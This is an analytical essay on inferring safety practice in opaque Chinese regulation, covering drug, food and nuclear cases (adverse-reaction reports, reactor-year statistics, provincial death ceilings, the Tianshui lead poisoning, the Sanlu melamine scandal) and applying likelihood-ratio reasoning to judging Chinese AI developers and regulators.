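# Judging AI safety practice in China from indirect evidence: methods from drug, food and nuclear regulation

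## What is being judged, and how indirect evidence counts

China regulates medicines, food, nuclear power and, in recent years, artificial intelligence through government bodies that publish only part of what they know. Outsiders cannot freely see inspections, incident reports or company records, and the press and courts do not reliably reveal them. This is an opaque regulatory system. Safety practice is what a firm does day to day to prevent harm. Outsiders who want to judge it at a Chinese drug factory, dairy or reactor have had to infer it from indirect evidence, meaning observable signs such as accident counts or adopted standards.

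More people now need such inferences about AI. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, reported that in September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence" and to open a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither government can make much use of the channel without some idea of which incidents the other would notice and report. Companies have a stake too. Fortune (2026) reported that Airbnb was using a model from the Chinese firm Alibaba for customer service, and that the coding startup Cursor had built its own model on one from Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup. By November the Trump administration was weighing disclosure requirements for American companies that use Chinese models, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*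 (Maxwell, 2026).

The opacity is partly internal. John Yasuda, who wrote a book on the failures of Chinese food regulation, said in *China's Policy Failures*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, that information travels badly up the Chinese hierarchy because "no one wants to be the bearer of bad news". He pointed to the local officials in Wuhan who delayed reports of a new virus. So when Beijing reports no problem, it may be hiding one or may never have heard of it, and the two cases look the same to a foreign analyst. The central government also has to infer what its provinces and firms do, often from the same numbers the analyst uses.

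### Five things that come apart

"How safe is Chinese food?" can mean at least five different questions, and an answer to one is often a poor answer to another.

Written rules, such as laws, standards and licence conditions, are the easiest to see. China passed a Food Safety Law in 2009 and revised it heavily in 2015 (Lepeintre and Sun, *Building Food Safety Governance in China*, 2018). Regulatory capacity, meaning the staff, money, skill and authority a regulator has to find and correct unsafe practice, can't be learned from the text of a law. In the same book's foreword, European Commission officials note that 98% of China's small food companies have fewer than ten employees. A modest inspectorate could apply a law to a few hundred large dairies, but even a large one may be unable to apply it to so many small firms.

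Enforcement is what the regulator does with its capacity, and the published figures can be very large but still hard to interpret. *China's food-safety governance system*, a blog essay, cites testimony by a head of the food regulator that inspectors made more than 15 million inspections in nine months and found more than 500,000 illegal acts. (The essay dates this to 2012, before the agency he led existed under that name, so the year is probably wrong.) That is about one violation for every thirty inspections. Most firms may have obeyed the law, or inspectors may have gone where violations were hard to find or not looked closely. Enforcement can also be intense without being steady. Yasuda describes how the government sends out teams after a scandal to look for a particular additive or pesticide, then the effort dies down until the next disaster. Such campaign-style enforcement, in which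 short crackdowns ordered from above replace routine inspection, produces high totals for the months in which it runs.

Then there is company practice, which most outsiders care about and almost none can watch, and finally there are outcomes: poisonings, crashes, deaths.

Chinese aviation shows how far safety practice and outcomes can diverge. Crashes fell steeply after the 1990s, and Yasuda counts China as a world leader in aviation safety by the early 2000s. Yet his research includes a pilot who had trouble landing at a certain runway and feared losing his job if he reported it. Aviation authorities elsewhere want such reports because a mistake that one pilot survives may kill the next. A single anecdote cannot establish how many pilots kept quiet. Still, an analyst would need both kinds of evidence, because the crash record did not reveal this weakness and the anecdote alone would have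 suggested a much worse crash record than China had.

Some Chinese regulators do not distinguish a firm's safety practice from its outcomes. Yasuda asked food safety officials in several towns whether they would shut down a factory with a 20% chance of a safety incident, then 40%, 60% and 80%. Each time they replied, "Did the factory produce bad food or not?" An official who thinks that way will act on a poisoning but not on a near miss. His enforcement record will therefore follow known harm, and outsiders will learn very little from it about firms that have not yet hurt anyone.

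### The regulators

China's drug regulator has changed its name and rank several times, so older documents use different names for much the same body. As the State Food and Drug Administration (SFDA), it had a series of corruption scandals. The state executed its former head, Zheng Xiaoyu, in 2007, reportedly for taking bribes to approve substandard medicines, and demoted the agency the following year. In March 2013 the agency regained ministerial rank, with wider powers over food, as the China Food and Drug Administration (CFDA). *China's SFDA Becomes CFDA amidst Consolidation of Power and New Leadership* (Gaffney, 2013) describes this history. In 2018 the government dissolved the CFDA into a larger body, and its drug side became the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA).

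That larger body is the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which now oversees food. The restructuring merged the CFDA with the agencies for commerce, product quality, certification and standards, according to GaBI Online's *CFDA to come under national market supervision administration* (2018). The government meant the merger to improve coordination, but Yasuda judges that it made coordination worse, because an agency responsible for all consumer products ended up with only a few people in charge of food.

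China's National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA), part of the Ministry of Ecology and Environment, regulates nuclear safety. The *Nuclear Safety Law of the People's Republic of China* lists "independent regulation" among its principles. A review team from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA 2025) called the NNSA capable and independent, but warned that it would need many more trained staff. China then had 59 reactors in operation, up from 32 in 2016, and was building 32 more. By that account, the NNSA met the law's principle of independence while its capacity was under strain.

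The main authority for AI is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content. A company must register a public generative AI service with the CAC, and developers of the underlying models must undergo a security assessment. The CAC's director is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. A CAC approval therefore covers political content as well as other hazards, and an outsider cannot tell from the approval alone how much attention each received.

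Two technical bodies work alongside it. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, issued the AI Safety Governance Framework, which Asia Society considers the closest thing China has to an official list of the risks from the most advanced AI. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, publishes safety reports and tests models. Asia Society finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the United States, meaning that the people who know how to test advanced models are mostly not the people with power over those models.

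### The AI developers

A frontier AI developer trains general-purpose AI models that are near the most capable of their time. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier in the United States as largely a contest among three companies. China has many more contenders, some with unusual origins. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University. The other well-known startups are Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, MiniMax and StepFun. Among the large technology companies, Alibaba makes the Qwen family, and ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei all have their own models. Xiaomi, which sells phones and many other products, released its first models in 2025. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026, and within the month the model was among the top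 three on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models.

Evidence about DeepSeek's safety practice applies only to DeepSeek, so a regulator that understood five firms well could still know little about a sixth that appeared in June.

Many of these firms also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone can run, test and alter them. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) called it the largest open-weight model in the world. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, counted at least seven Chinese developers releasing highly capable systems this way. An outsider can therefore examine a model closely, much as a foreign buyer can test a pill, while knowing almost nothing about how the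 company made it or what it checked before release.

### What a sign is worth

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether practice in some industry is good or bad, and has seen one sign. The useful question is how much more probable that sign is if practice is good than if it is bad. This number is the likelihood ratio. To use it, the analyst starts with odds that practice is good, and multiplies:

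new odds = old odds × (probability of the sign if practice is good ÷ probability of the sign if practice is bad)

This example uses invented but plausible frequencies and starts with even odds that a system is well run. If 90% of well-run systems and 80% of badly run ones have a modern safety law, finding such a law multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125, which raises the probability that the system is well run from 50% to about 53%. If 40% of well-run systems and 10% of badly run ones let foreign inspectors arrive unannounced, finding that a regulator allows this multiplies the odds by 4, which raises the probability from 50% to 80%. A modern law is the more familiar mark of a good system, but it is weak evidence because most badly run systems have one too.

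The same arithmetic applies to missing signs. If the country has no safety law, the ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.2, and even odds fall to 1 to 2, or 33%. If it refuses unannounced inspectors, the ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.9, and even odds fall only to 2 to 3, or 40%. So it is worth checking whether a common sign such as a safety law is missing, and a refusal that most well-run systems would also make shouldn't count for much.

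Nobody has these frequencies, so an analyst has to estimate them. If the ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 8, the final probability could be from 67% to 89%. Dividing practice into only good and bad is also crude. But the exercise makes the analyst estimate how often the sign appears where practice is bad, which people tend to leave out.

China's drug, food and nuclear sectors can help with the estimates, because in many of their cases the truth later came out and we can look back at what the signs had been. The record can also be used to set the starting odds. Someone who believes that a country careless about milk will be careless about AI might begin at 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, and then even the unannounced inspectors raise the probability of good practice only to 31%. Someone else may think milk has no bearing on AI, begin at even odds, and still learn from the milk cases which kinds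 of sign deserve a high ratio. Whether the record predicts conduct in AI is a separate question from whether the methods for reading it carry over, and a person can answer yes to either one and no to the other.

### Signs from one source

The ratios for two signs can be multiplied only if, among well-run systems, seeing one sign does not make the other more likely, and the same holds among badly run ones. Two signs with a ratio of 4 each would then turn even odds into 16 to 1, or 94%. This condition usually fails when one authority issues both signs. An agency that publishes flattering accident figures will probably publish a flattering annual report as well, whatever the truth.

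Once the accident figures are out, the annual report should be weighed by how much more likely it is to follow them in a well-run system than in a badly run one. If it follows 95% of the time in well-run systems and 90% of the time in badly run ones, its likelihood ratio is about 1.06. Starting from even odds, the figures alone give an 80% probability that the system is well run, and adding the report raises the odds to 4.2 to 1, or 81%. Further publications from the same office would add about as little.

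In Chinese AI governance, sources that look independent often involve the same people or institutions. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, Zhou Bowen, who directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, and its vice-chairs include people from CAICT and from a research institute of the police ministry. If TC260 issues a standard, CAICT praises a model's safety and the Shanghai laboratory publishes a policy on dangerous capabilities, an analyst who treats these as three independent pieces of evidence has counted some of the same people more than once. Safety pledges can also be repeated. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, from 2025, describes how companies' earlier commitments under CAICT were reissued, slightly expanded, under the China AI Safety and Development Association, a newer network that includes CAICT.

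The same caution applies to those who do the reporting. Concordia AI, a Beijing group, produces a good deal of the English-language material on Chinese AI safety, and it also published the Shanghai laboratory's risk framework jointly with the laboratory. This is a reason to seek confirmation from someone who was not involved in the work, though not a reason to distrust Concordia's account.

### Costly signals and spoiled measures

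A costly signal is an act that a careless firm or regulator would be unlikely to copy because it would lose money, time or face by doing so. The act has to hurt careless organisations more than careful ones, so a fee that every company can afford doesn't distinguish between them, however large it is. A visit from a foreign inspector meets this condition because it hurts a dirty plant more than a clean one. So does a nuclear peer review, in which staff from other operators examine a reactor, because it hurts a badly run operator more than a well-run one.

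China's request for an IAEA review in 2025 looks like a signal of this kind. A team of 24 spent 12 days on the review and observed the regulator's work at sites including a power plant, a research reactor, a waste facility and a hospital. The team took the request as a sign of openness, and a government that expected humiliation would be unlikely to have asked. But a host can prepare for a scheduled visit, which limits the risk of embarrassment. The government took a greater risk by planning to publish the final report, including its recommendations. The request deserves a ratio well above that of a nuclear safety law and well below that of an unannounced inspection.

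Signing a pledge takes little effort by comparison. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks, policies saying which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. AI Frontiers found that by late 2025 none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments and that compliance was patchy worldwide. Holding back a product is harder, because delays and restrictions can drive customers to a rival. Headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* from September and October 2026 report a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and curbs on offensive cyber use of Kimi. A careless company would rather avoid such measures, unless it feared the regulator more than losing customers.

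Good evidence can become weak once people are rewarded for producing it. In 2004 the Chinese government began giving each province a "death ceiling", a maximum number of workplace deaths, and a provincial leader who exceeded it could expect to miss promotion. Reported deaths fell by about 45% between 2005 and 2012. In *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), an interview published by the American Economic Association, the economist Raymond Fisman explained that he and Yongxiang Wang had found that leaders with a ceiling of 1,300 made sure to report 1,300 deaths and not 1,301. Before careers depended on the count, a low figure might have appeared in, say, 60% of safe provinces and 20% of dangerous ones, a ratio of 3. Once officials everywhere are trying to meet the target, the shares might be 95% and 90%, and the ratio falls almost to 1.

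Firms also adapt to the measures used to judge them. Milk quality tests measured nitrogen as a stand-in for protein, and in 2008 the dairy company Sanlu turned out to have been selling watered-down milk and infant formula with added melamine, an industrial chemical rich in nitrogen. More than 300,000 children were affected, by Yasuda's figures. A passing result had been a fair sign of decent milk until someone worked out how to pass the test without it. The drug companies whose trial data the regulator targeted in its 2015 campaign also had an incentive to game the evidence, since they stood to gain approvals.

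A manipulated measure may still be useful evidence. Fisman and Wang found that provinces' year-end figures clustered at or just under their ceilings, with a sharp break there that did not appear in the figures through the third quarter. They concluded that officials were adjusting the final count, which they could not have seen from any single province's total.

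## Accident and incident records

An accident count equals the number of accidents that happened multiplied by the reporting rate, which is the share of those accidents that somebody recorded and disclosed.

recorded incidents = true incidents × reporting rate

Outsiders see only the accidents that are disclosed. If an industry has 100 accidents in a year and discloses 10, then a decade later has 60 and discloses half, the published count triples from 10 to 30 even though accidents have fallen by 40%. The published count can also fall while accidents rise. A count of zero is the hardest to interpret, because it can mean either that nothing happened or that nobody reported anything.

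### Why more drug reactions can be good news

An adverse drug reaction is a harmful effect of a medicine taken at its normal dose. China has collected reports of these reactions since 1999. The national network received 2.597 million reports in 2024, 17.5% of them serious, according to *Drug Adverse Reaction Report from China for 2024 Highlights Trends* (2025), a summary of the official annual report by the consultancy Cisema. That was about a tenth of the 25.872 million reports received since 1999. The annual number rose again in 2025, to more than 2.7 million, according to GMT8 Press' *People over the age of 65 are at high risk* (2026).

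Reports rose over that period because people changed their reporting habits and the state built systems for reporting reactions, not because Chinese medicines became several times more dangerous. *Course of development of pharmacovigilance systems in China* (Wang, Dong and Tian, 2024) describes how the legal rules, organisations and technical systems for monitoring drug safety took shape over the previous five years. Wang, Dong and Tian work at the drug regulator's evaluation centre and have some interest in showing progress. But Hu, who works at Shanghai's monitoring centre, also found marked growth in reports and a better network in *Takeaways from the National Annual Reports on Adverse Drug Reaction Monitoring (2020-2024)* (2025), and added that drug makers still took too little part.

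The breakdown of reports by source supports Hu. The Shanghai Medical Products Administration's *2025 年三季度上海市药品不良反应监测报告* shows that hospitals and clinics filed 13,470 of the city's 14,298 reports in the third quarter of 2025, or 94%. Drug sellers filed another 820, and everyone else filed eight. Manufacturers may file through a separate channel, so these figures do not prove that they reported nothing. Still, a count like this mostly reflects how diligently doctors and pharmacists file reports.

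European figures show how much the number of reports depends on diligence in reporting. Slovenia received 3,077 new reports of suspected adverse drug reactions in 2025, according to *Poročanje o domnevnih neželenih učinkih zdravil za uporabo v humani medicini* (2026), the annual report of its medicines agency, JAZMP. Lithuania received 1,049, excluding follow-ups, according to the equivalent report from its agency, VVKT, *Pranešimų apie įtariamas nepageidaujamas reakcijas į vaistus metinė ataskaita*. That is roughly 1,450 reports per million people in Slovenia (population about 2.1 million) and 360 in Lithuania (about 2.9 million). Both countries apply the same European drug law and buy many of the same products, so the fourfold gap is not evidence that Lithuanian medicines are safer. China's 2024 total works out at about 1,840 per million, higher than either, and is an equally poor measure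 of the quality of Chinese medicines.

Regulators get around unknown reporting rates by comparing proportions. If rashes make up 5% of reports for all other medicines but 20% of reports for one antibiotic, the antibiotic deserves a closer look, whether doctors report a twentieth of all reactions or half of them. The reporting rate cancels out as long as it is about the same for every medicine. An outsider can use the same method to find a bad product in Chinese data. An outsider judging the regulator should treat a rising total number of reports as mildly favourable evidence, and as weaker evidence where hospitals have a target number of reports to file, since staff can meet the target with trivial ones.

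### A clean nuclear record

Nuclear power, by contrast, has an almost empty record. Countries rate nuclear events on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which runs from 1 to 7, with each level meant to be about ten times as severe as the one before. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and 4 to 7 are accidents. Events with no safety significance are rated Level 0. A Level 2 event might expose a worker to more radiation than the legal annual limit, or reveal a serious failure in a plant's safety systems that did no harm. Chernobyl and Fukushima were Level 7.

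Ding and Li, in a paper accepted in January 2026, report that Chinese reactors had run for 407 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year is one reactor-year) by the end of 2020 without an event above Level 2. CGTN (2024), the state broadcaster's English service, makes a slightly stronger claim for the period to June 2019, of more than 300 reactor-years with nothing "at or above Level 2". The difference may come only from translation, since the usual Chinese expression for "above" a number includes the number itself. The arithmetic below uses the stronger claim.

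How much safety does a record like that establish? Suppose events of this kind strike at random, at a constant average rate of λ per reactor-year. The chance of seeing none in T reactor-years is then e^(−λT). To find the highest rate that the clean record leaves reasonably open, set this chance to 5% and solve for λ:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 ÷ T, or about 3 ÷ T

With T = 407, the 95% upper bound is 3 ÷ 407, or 0.0074 events per reactor-year, which is one event per 136 reactor-years. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no events over this period would have been less than 5%. At the upper bound, the 59 reactors that the IAEA counted in 2025 would have an event about every two years and four months. So the clean record rules out a disastrously run industry but is consistent with a wide range of lower event rates.

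The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a clean record suggests that a fleet is well run. If a well-run fleet has an event every 10,000 reactor-years on average and a badly run one has an event every 1,000, the probability of 407 reactor-years without an event is 0.96 for the well-run fleet and 0.67 for the badly run one. The ratio is about 1.4, so an analyst who began at even odds would move to a 59% probability that the fleet is well run.

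The record had since grown to more than 600 reactor-years by April 2025, according to an environment ministry official cited in CGTN's *China's nuclear power units maintain good safety performance* (2025). With 59 reactors operating, the next twenty months would add about 100 reactor-years, for a total of about 700 by the end of 2026. The official said the units had operated safely. The calculation below assumes this still means no event at Level 2 or above.

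| Clean reactor-years | 95% upper bound | Chance of a clean record at 1 in 1,000 | Chance at 1 in 10,000 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 407 (end of 2020) | 1 in 136 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1.4 |
| 600 (April 2025) | 1 in 200 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 1.7 |
| 700 (end of 2026, estimated) | 1 in 233 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 1.9 |
| 1,540 | 1 in 513 | 0.21 | 0.86 | 4.0 |

The last row gives the length of clean record that would be as strong evidence as the unannounced foreign inspections in the earlier example. With 32 reactors under construction in 2025, China could reach that length in the late 2030s. Until then, several decades of operation without a serious event remain modest evidence, because serious events are rare even in a badly run fleet.

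The two assumed rates are guesses, but world experience gives a rough check on them. WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments* summarises work by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, who found 0.002 to 0.003 damaging events per plant per year since Chernobyl. At the middle of that range, a fleet would have had about a 36% chance of no such event in 407 reactor-years. Their definition is looser than Level 2 in some ways, since it includes uranium mines, fuel factories and any event that killed someone or cost more than $50,000. WISE also campaigns against nuclear power. Still, the comparison suggests that a Chinese fleet no safer than the world average would have had a fair chance of a clean record by 2020.

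Critics have reached gloomier conclusions from their own reactor-year calculations, which depend just as heavily on assumptions. An essay on Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, used a figure of 4,922 reactor-years per major accident and a forecast of 71 plants in China by 2020. It divided the first number by the second and concluded that China would "most probably" have a major accident within 69 years. But 69 years is the average wait, and the chance of an accident within that time is about 63%. China also built plants more slowly than forecast. More importantly, the calculation assumes that Chinese plants are as safe as others, when an analyst wants to find out whether they are.

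The formula also treats all reactor-years alike. The number of operating units has quadrupled since 2012, according to a vice-minister quoted in *China safely expands nuclear power capacity* (Hou, 2026). Most of the experience therefore comes from young reactors and shows little about how operators will cope with old ones.

The analysis so far assumes that outsiders would have heard of any event at Level 2 or above. That is a safe assumption at the top of the scale, because a large release drifts across borders. Swedish monitors detected the Chernobyl release before Moscow announced the accident. But a Level 2 or 3 event can go undetected outside the plant. National authorities write the reports on the international event website and are responsible for them (IAEA, 2026), so nobody outside the country checks for missing ones. If a badly run fleet disclosed only half of its serious events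 and a well-run one disclosed all of them, the chance of a clean published record in the bad fleet would rise from 0.67 to 0.82, and the likelihood ratio at 407 reactor-years would drop from 1.4 to less than 1.2.

### Small events and missing reports

Because serious events are rare, engineers learn mostly from small ones: a pump that failed to start, a valve that someone left closed. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, describe how a few of these reach the international level, more reach the national regulator, and thousands stay inside the utility. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* reports that French operators record about 12,000 events a year, of which 600 to 800 count as significant for nuclear safety, yet almost none appear in the INES database. With the 58 reactors France then had, that is more than 200 events per reactor every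 year, including 10 to 14 significant ones. The high count reflects thorough reporting by French operators, not an unusually dangerous fleet.

In a question-and-answer piece on Dialogue Earth, a defender of the Chinese industry said that an event at the Daya Bay plant, near Hong Kong, did not even reach level 0, and that level 1 events were very rare in China. He may have been right about both, but a low count of small events can be a bad sign. In an invented example, a well-run fleet has one minor event per reactor each year and discloses 90% of them, while a badly run fleet has three and discloses 10%. Across 59 reactors, the first would publish about 53 events a year and the second about 18, so an analyst who favoured the lower count would choose the badly run fleet.

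An independent record would help estimate the reporting rate. *The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database* contains 1,250 events with expert analysis of their causes, and its compilers describe it as the largest open database of its kind. Ding and Li point out that it does not include Chinese operators. Its lack of Chinese events is therefore not evidence about the safety of Chinese reactors.

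### Doctored totals

Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, used the provincial "death ceilings" to test directly whether an outsider can detect manipulation from published numbers alone, though the ceilings concern workplace deaths, which lie outside the drug, food and nuclear sectors.

One study compared the accidental deaths that Chinese provinces reported with the ceilings set for them, without using inspectors' files or whistleblowers. Each province had a separate ceiling for each category of accidental death. The study sorted all the reported figures by their distance from their own ceiling and counted how many fell just below it and how many just above.

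If provinces reported deaths honestly, their totals would not cluster just below the ceiling. A province that expects about 1,300 deaths and has a ceiling of 1,300 will often end the year 30 or 40 higher or lower by luck alone, and it is about as likely to finish between 1,301 and 1,310 as between 1,291 and 1,300. Suppose 20 provincial totals land within ten deaths of their ceilings, and 18 of them are at or below the ceiling. If each side were equally likely, 18 or more would fall at or below it only about once in 5,000 tries. The break that Fisman and Wang found at the ceilings appeared in every category of death.

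Officials who saw the limit approaching could have prevented deaths by closing dangerous mines in December. This probably happened in places and would have lowered the totals, but it could not easily produce a sharp cutoff at the limit, because officials cannot control exactly how many deaths occur. Altering the records could produce one. The third-quarter figures show no break, although officials still had time to save lives then and no reason yet to alter the records, which also fits falsification.

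It is much harder to estimate how many deaths officials hid. If a province's true count was far over its ceiling and it reported a figure well under it, the data near the ceiling would show no sign of this. Fisman and Wang also found larger declines in reported deaths where provinces had given municipal officials safety incentives too, and took this as a sign that incentives at the two levels reinforce each other. The declines could mean that workplaces became safer or that more officials had a reason to under-report, and the published totals can't show which.

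The technique needs a known threshold, many separate figures and someone whose career depends on which side of the threshold the figures fall. Chinese accident rules provide another set of thresholds. They grade accidents by death toll, with steps at 3, 10 and 30, and send more senior investigators at each step. A surplus of accidents with exactly 2, 9 or 29 deaths would be suspicious. The nuclear record has too few events for this test. It shows a few events at Level 1 and none at Level 2, a pattern that either honest or dishonest rating could produce.

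### Tianshui

A single concealed case can show at which stage reports go missing. One came to light in 2025 at the Heshi Peixin kindergarten, a private school with 251 children in the city of Tianshui, in the north-western province of Gansu.

Early in 2024 the principal decided that more colourful food would attract parents. With the school investor's approval, she had the cooks buy industrial pigments online, in packets marked inedible, and mix them into sausage rolls and date cakes. The children ate these dishes about six times a month from May 2024. The yellow pigment was more than a fifth lead by weight. Samples of the two dishes contained 1,340 and 1,052 milligrams of lead per kilogram, against a legal limit of 0.5. These details come from the provincial inquiry, which the Chongqing Daily (2025) printed in full. The school had earlier used an edible colouring that was cheaper but less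 bright, so cost was not the motive.

Between May 2024 and June 2025, seven of the kindergarten's children had abnormal blood-lead results at Tianshui's Second People's Hospital. Hospital staff altered two of the results, from 292 micrograms per litre to 42 and from 440 to 103. Chinese doctors treat 100 as the level at which a child's result becomes abnormal, so the first change made a poisoned child appear healthy. The other five results were recorded accurately. One child tested high in November 2024 and five more times over the next half-year. Nobody connected the seven cases or warned the kindergarten, so falsification explains only part of why nothing reached the public for more than a year.

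The other safeguards also failed. The district's market regulator inspected the school's food every quarter as a formality, and a local inspector took shopping cards from the investor. The education bureau ignored the school's lack of a licence. The kitchen had surveillance cameras under a scheme meant to let people see into kitchens, and police later used the footage to confirm how the cooks had prepared the food. An outsider counting inspections and cameras in 2024 would have judged this kindergarten safe.

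On 1 July 2025 the district's police and market regulator received a report of abnormal results (Ma and Zhou, 2025, *8 held after children found with abnormal blood lead levels*). Gansu's disease-control centre then tested 267 blood samples from children and staff over two days. Nearly all the lead in blood is in the red cells, but the technicians let the samples stand for two hours and forty minutes, so the cells sank, and then tested only the clear plasma from the top. The results were far below the true levels.

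Parents who distrusted the local results took their children to Xi'an, in the neighbouring province of Shaanxi, where hospitals found far more lead than the local tests had. The laboratories in Xi'an did not answer to officials in Gansu, and lead stays in a child's blood for weeks, so anyone with the right equipment could check. On 8 July Tianshui's authorities announced that 233 children had abnormal levels. McCarthy reported for CNN, in *Local government investigation into kindergarten lead poisoning in China reveals deep distrust*, that many people doubted even that account. Gansu took over the case on 12 July, supervised by a team from the central government's food safety office, and published its findings on 20 July, raising the number of affected children to 247 out of 251.

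China Digital Times, a site that tracks Chinese censorship and online debate, called the report unusually frank. Police had arrested six people. Discipline inspectors had opened cases against 17 officials and medical managers, including the heads of the hospital and the disease-control centre, which, according to the report, had obstructed the inquiry. Ten more senior officials, among them Tianshui's party secretary and mayor, faced proceedings for failures of oversight. Sixth Tone's *Gansu Kindergarten Poisoning* (2025) covers most of this in English.

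Dang reported in *China lead poisoning* that both the hospital and the disease-control centre had falsified results. In its text, the inquiry accused the hospital of altering data but attributed the centre's low readings to careless procedure, followed by evasion once investigators arrived. If the text is right, careless testing can hide a mass poisoning almost as well as deliberate falsification.

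A province investigating its own agencies has reasons to stop early, but some other evidence supports the finding about the cause. The inquiry found that the food was clean at three other kindergartens in which the same investor was involved, and more than 400 of their children had normal blood tests. Investigators also found no lead pollution in the air, soil or water around the school, and a national laboratory in Beijing analysed the soil and water samples. Some parents had suspected pollution from a smelter, but that would probably have affected the other schools' children or contaminated the soil.

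The Tianshui case can't be used to estimate a national reporting rate. China has more than 200,000 kindergartens, and this case became known because parents could afford to travel and the harm showed up in a routine test. Any sample of known cases leaves out successful concealments. The frankness of the final report is much stronger evidence of how the authorities behave after the public learns of a scandal than of how they behave before.

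### Archives built from the press

Some outsiders have tried to bypass official counts by making their own. In 2011 Wu Heng, then a graduate student at Fudan University in Shanghai, and a group of volunteers set up the website Throw It Out the Window, which gathered press reports of food scandals from 2004 onwards and let readers search them by place and type of food. Such an archive depends on what journalists could find and editors dared to print, rather than on what a regulator chooses to publish.

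Compiling incidents from press reports changes the bias without removing it. A city with several competitive newspapers will contribute more entries than a poor county with none, regardless of how safe the food is in either place. Reporters also cover hazards such as dyed buns and recycled cooking oil more readily than the bacteria that cause much ordinary food poisoning. After a national scandal such as the melamine milk of 2008, editors look for similar cases and readers send them in, so a surge of entries may reflect more attention rather than more incidents. Chinese investigative journalism has also shrunk since the early 2010s, so a fall in press-reported scandals over the same years would not prove that food had become safer.

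An archive like Wu's is most reliable as proof that something happens. One well-documented case of industrial dye in buns establishes that a producer used it and that inspection failed to stop it, even if the rest of the collection is skewed. The archive can also help estimate the reporting rate, which official statistics never contain. Suppose, with invented figures, that the press archive lists 80 incidents in a province and the regulator's list includes 20 of them. If journalists and inspectors find incidents independently, the regulator catches about a quarter of all incidents, so a regulator's list of 100 would imply a true total of around 400.

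Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake, and it also requires their two samples to be independent. In China the two lists of incidents are often not independent, because many press reports begin with a regulator's announcement, and incidents that an official wants hidden may stay out of both lists. Both problems make the overlap larger than it would be if the lists were independent, so the estimate that the regulator recorded a quarter of incidents would be too high, and the true number of incidents would probably be higher than 400.

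## Official test results and company data

Incident counts depend on someone reporting harm, whereas a test can find a bad batch before anyone falls ill. China's regulators publish millions of test results. But a bad product can pass, as Sanlu's milk did when the test estimated protein from nitrogen and the milk contained added melamine, which is high in nitrogen.

### Melamine in milk

To turn a nitrogen reading into a figure for milk protein, laboratories multiply it by 6.38, because nitrogen makes up about 15.7% of the protein by weight. The shortcut works as long as nearly all the nitrogen comes from protein. Melamine is about two-thirds nitrogen, so one gram contains 0.667 grams of it, and the test converts this to

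0.667 × 6.38 ≈ 4.25 grams of protein.

Suppose a dealer has a kilogram of milk containing 32 grams of protein, or 3.2%. Adding 250 grams of water gives him a quarter more to sell but cuts the protein to 2.56%. For the milk to test at 3.0%, the measured protein must rise by 5.5 grams, which takes 1.3 grams of melamine.

A second measurement would have exposed the dealer. Acid makes milk proteins clump, so a laboratory can filter them out and measure the nitrogen left in the liquid. This remaining nitrogen is about 5% of the total in ordinary milk and would be about 19% in the dealer's milk. Food chemists had reason to look for melamine, because melamine in pet food had killed thousands of animals in 2007 (Watkins, 2009, *Melamine analysis at the forefront*).

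Xinhua's *Inspection exemptions for food producers cancelled* (2008) reported that China's quality watchdog admitted its inspectors had never tested dairy products for melamine. Since 2000, a product that passed state or provincial inspections three times in a row could earn an exemption from most further inspection, and the dairy company Sanlu had one. A shopper who trusted the exemption label was relying on a few passed tests that could not detect melamine. Once inspectors did test for it, they found it in 69 batches of infant formula from 22 companies, including the well-known brands Mengniu and Yili.

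Sanlu had much better information about the melamine in its products than the government did. *The Melamine Incident* (Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues, 2009), a paper by World Health Organization staff, gives the chronology that Chinese authorities supplied. Parents complained to Sanlu from December 2007, and the first child died on 1 May 2008. Sanlu detected melamine in its products in June and told the local government in August, but the provincial government heard only on 9 September. According to the indictment of Sanlu's managers, as reported by the NZ Herald, the company made another 72 batches of tainted formula after 2 August. The defendants admitted that the company had gone on selling products with up to 10 milligrams of melamine per kilogram.

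The problem came to light through sick children and a foreign shareholder. The New Zealand dairy group Fonterra, which owned 43% of Sanlu, knew by 2 August. *Embassy officials slow to call toxic alert* (O'Sullivan, 2008) reports what followed, using the New Zealand foreign ministry's timeline. Fonterra gave the New Zealand embassy in Beijing an informal indication on 14 August and pressed local officials for a full recall, but the embassy alerted the Chinese government only on 9 September, when Wellington ordered it to. The same day, Shanghai Daily reported that 14 infants in Gansu had kidney stones after drinking one brand of formula. By then, nine months had passed since the first complaints, and Sanlu had held the key test result for about three months.

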